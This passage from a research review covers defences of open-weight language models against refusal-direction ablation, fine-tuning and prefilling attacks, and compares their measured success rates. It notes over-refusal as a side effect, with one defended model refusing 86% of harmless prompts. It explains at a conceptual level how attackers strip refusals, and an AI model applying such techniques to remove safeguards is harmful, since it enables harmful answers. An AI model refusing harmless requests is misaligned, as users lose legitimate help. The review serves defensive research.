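Here h is the model's activations for a harmful request, δ is the attacker's change to them, ε is the maximum length of δ, and S measures how strongly the model favours refusing over answering. The inner search finds the allowed change that lowers S the most. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite that change.

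Continuous adversarial training makes these changes to the embeddings, while latent adversarial training makes them to activations in later layers. Yu and colleagues replaced the search with directional ablation. During training, their method removes the refusal direction from the activations of some harmful requests, and the model learns to refuse without it. The method recalculates the direction every few steps because training changes it. It leaves harmless requests unaltered so that the model continues to answer them.

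The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, averaged over three judge models.

| Additional training | Optimised suffixes | Requests rewritten by another model | Ablation of the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary refusal examples | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| Changes to embeddings | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| Changes to later activations | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
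| Ablation | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

Training on altered embeddings or activations also made models more robust to text attacks, even though the training included none. It helped less against ablation. Only training under ablation greatly reduced all three attack success rates. It cut the success of ablation from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma 7B, and lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by less than one point.

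Yu and colleagues offer an explanation for why training under ablation also helps against text attacks. They found that successful text attacks push a request's activations away from the refusal direction. When they restored the activations' usual component along that direction, the attacks mostly stopped working. A model that can refuse without this component should therefore resist both ablation and text that suppresses it. The text attacks that still worked often led the model to answer in another language or in slang, which the prompts used to calculate the direction did not cover.

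The size of the changes could explain why the other two methods gave less protection against ablation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, ablation moved the activation (5, 5) by 7 units. Training a model to refuse despite changes of up to 2 units would never expose it to one that large. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Spreading out the refusal signal

Most refusals are short and similarly worded. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this concentrates the refusal signal in one direction, where an attacker can easily find it. They trained three small models to give longer refusals that first describe the topic neutrally, then decline to help and explain the ethical reasons.

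| Model | Original model's refusal rate, before and after ablation | Refusal rate after training on longer refusals, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 9.1 percentage points in models trained on the longer refusals, compared with 78 to 80 points in models without that training. In the smallest model, ablation reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 38% before the training and by 13% after it, which fits the explanation.

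Ablation also did more damage to the defended models. The share of coherent answers from the defended Llama 2 7B fell from 100% to 89.1%, and its general knowledge score fell by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 points for the original model. An attacker who removed the remaining refusals might end up with a worse model.

Some of the protection may come from the extra refusal training rather than the length of the answers, because the main comparison is with the original models, which had not trained on the same 4,289 harmful prompts. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary refusal examples hardly changed the success of ablation on Llama 3 8B but halved it on Gemma 7B. A model trained on the same prompts with short refusals would separate the two effects. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, so their results don't show whether longer refusals help against others.

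### Rerouting harmful activations

Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, trains a model so that activations associated with harmful content end up at right angles to where they were before. The method does not depend on strengthening refusal. If an attack gets past the refusal, the model should produce nonsense instead of a harmful answer.

Che and colleagues included rerouting among their unlearning methods. It struck the best balance between losing biology knowledge and keeping general ability, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 means losing all of the knowledge and none of the ability. The best text attack raised its biology score only from 0.26 to 0.28, so testing with text alone would have suggested that the knowledge was gone. The best internal attack raised the score to 0.66, close to the original model's 0.70.

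### Defences that stop only the attack they were built for

One defence against harmful fine-tuning, tampering attack resistance (TAR), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that it still prefers refusals after them. Che and colleagues used TAR as the tamper-resistant method in their unlearning experiment.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether defences against fine-tuning also stop a direction-based edit in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. On Llama 3.1 8B, the edit succeeded on 99% of harmful requests without a defence and on 79% to 98% with one. A request counted as answered if any of many attempts succeeded, so these figures overstate how often a single edited model would answer.

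They also developed a defence that simulates ablation during training. The table shows how it compares with TAR.

| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of a direction-based edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| Trained against fine-tuning (TAR) | 50.4% | 83% |
| Trained against ablation | 76.8% | 65% |
| Trained against both | 43.0% | 67% |

Training a model against ablation did not protect it from fine-tuning attacks, and training it against fine-tuning attacks protected it only modestly from ablation. Training against both preserved most of the benefit of each, but both attacks still succeeded on a large share of requests.

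Kuo and colleagues argue that defences against fine-tuning wrongly assume that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful. Removing the model's refusals can be enough, and making the model harder to train does not stop an attacker from removing them.

A defence's strength can also vary greatly between experiments. Elsewhere in the same paper, TAR held the direction-based edit to 26% on the same model and benchmark. But that defended model scored 47.4% on a test of general knowledge, against the original's 68.0%, so some of its apparent resistance may have come from lost ability.

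### One benchmark for seven defences

In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison of seven defences on eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four attacks that edit weights and a fifth, prefilling, that supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. A classifier scored the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 1. The table shows the lowest and highest average scores across the five attacks for five of the defences.

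| Defence | Lowest average harm | Highest average harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.003 | 0.51 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Training under ablation (Yu and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Training under ablation (Kuo and colleagues) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| INSEP | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Latent adversarial training looks almost perfect against one attack but offers much weaker protection against another, so testing a defense against a single attack can be misleading. Some of its apparent robustness also came from refusing too much. With this training, the smallest Llama model refused 86% of harmless prompts.

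Yu and colleagues reported that their defence cut ablation's success rate from 53% to 10%, but in the benchmark by Brugere and colleagues, the average harm under ablation was higher with that defence (0.64) than with none (0.46). The two papers used mostly different models. Brugere and colleagues also retrained the earlier defences with their published default settings, which may not have suited the new models, and chose the edit that worked best on each defended model. Their own defence came first in the benchmark, so an independent comparison that tuned every method equally would be more convincing.

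### Hiding the direction from the attacker

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues propose, tries to make the refusal direction hard to estimate. Its training reduces the quantity

d = (average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts)² / (sum of the two variances)

where each average and variance describes how far activations extend along the estimated refusal direction. In the earlier example, the averages were 7 and 2. If both variances are 1, d is 25/2 = 12.5. If training brings the averages to 4.6 and 4.4 without changing the variances, d falls to 0.02. An attacker who subtracts one average from the other then gets a short vector that says little about refusal.

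The training also penalises any departure from the original model's refusals and helpful answers, so the model has to base its refusals on something that remains when the estimated direction is removed. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probability that a harmful prompt extended further along the estimated direction than a harmless one fell from 99.7% to 48.8%, about chance level. Another direction still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, but removing it did not make the model comply either. A model can evidently represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests along a direction that its refusals do not depend on.

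Other defences plant a decoy signal, which the attacker removes while leaving the real refusal mechanism in place. Young cites a 2026 study by Muhamed and colleagues in which such a decoy cut the success rate of an automated edit on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%.

INSEP was less effective when the attacker could look for the direction in more places. Worst-case harm on Llama 3.2 1B then reached 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Extending the training to those places lowered it to 0.13 but took more than three times as many training steps. Most of the attacks estimated the direction from prompts similar to those used to train the defence, although a test with unrelated prompts on one model gave much the same result.

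Young warns that these defences may lose their value against an attacker who does not estimate a direction. The optimisation-based edit in his study works without one, but Brugere and colleagues did not test a weight edit of this kind, so it is unclear how well INSEP would resist it.

After a short fine-tuning run on harmful examples, the seven defended versions of Llama 3.2 1B had harm scores between 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model. INSEP, which had kept the harm score to 0.15 under the worst weight edit, scored 0.72. The defences differed widely in how well they resisted direction-based edits, but someone with a copy of the weights could get around all of them by fine-tuning.
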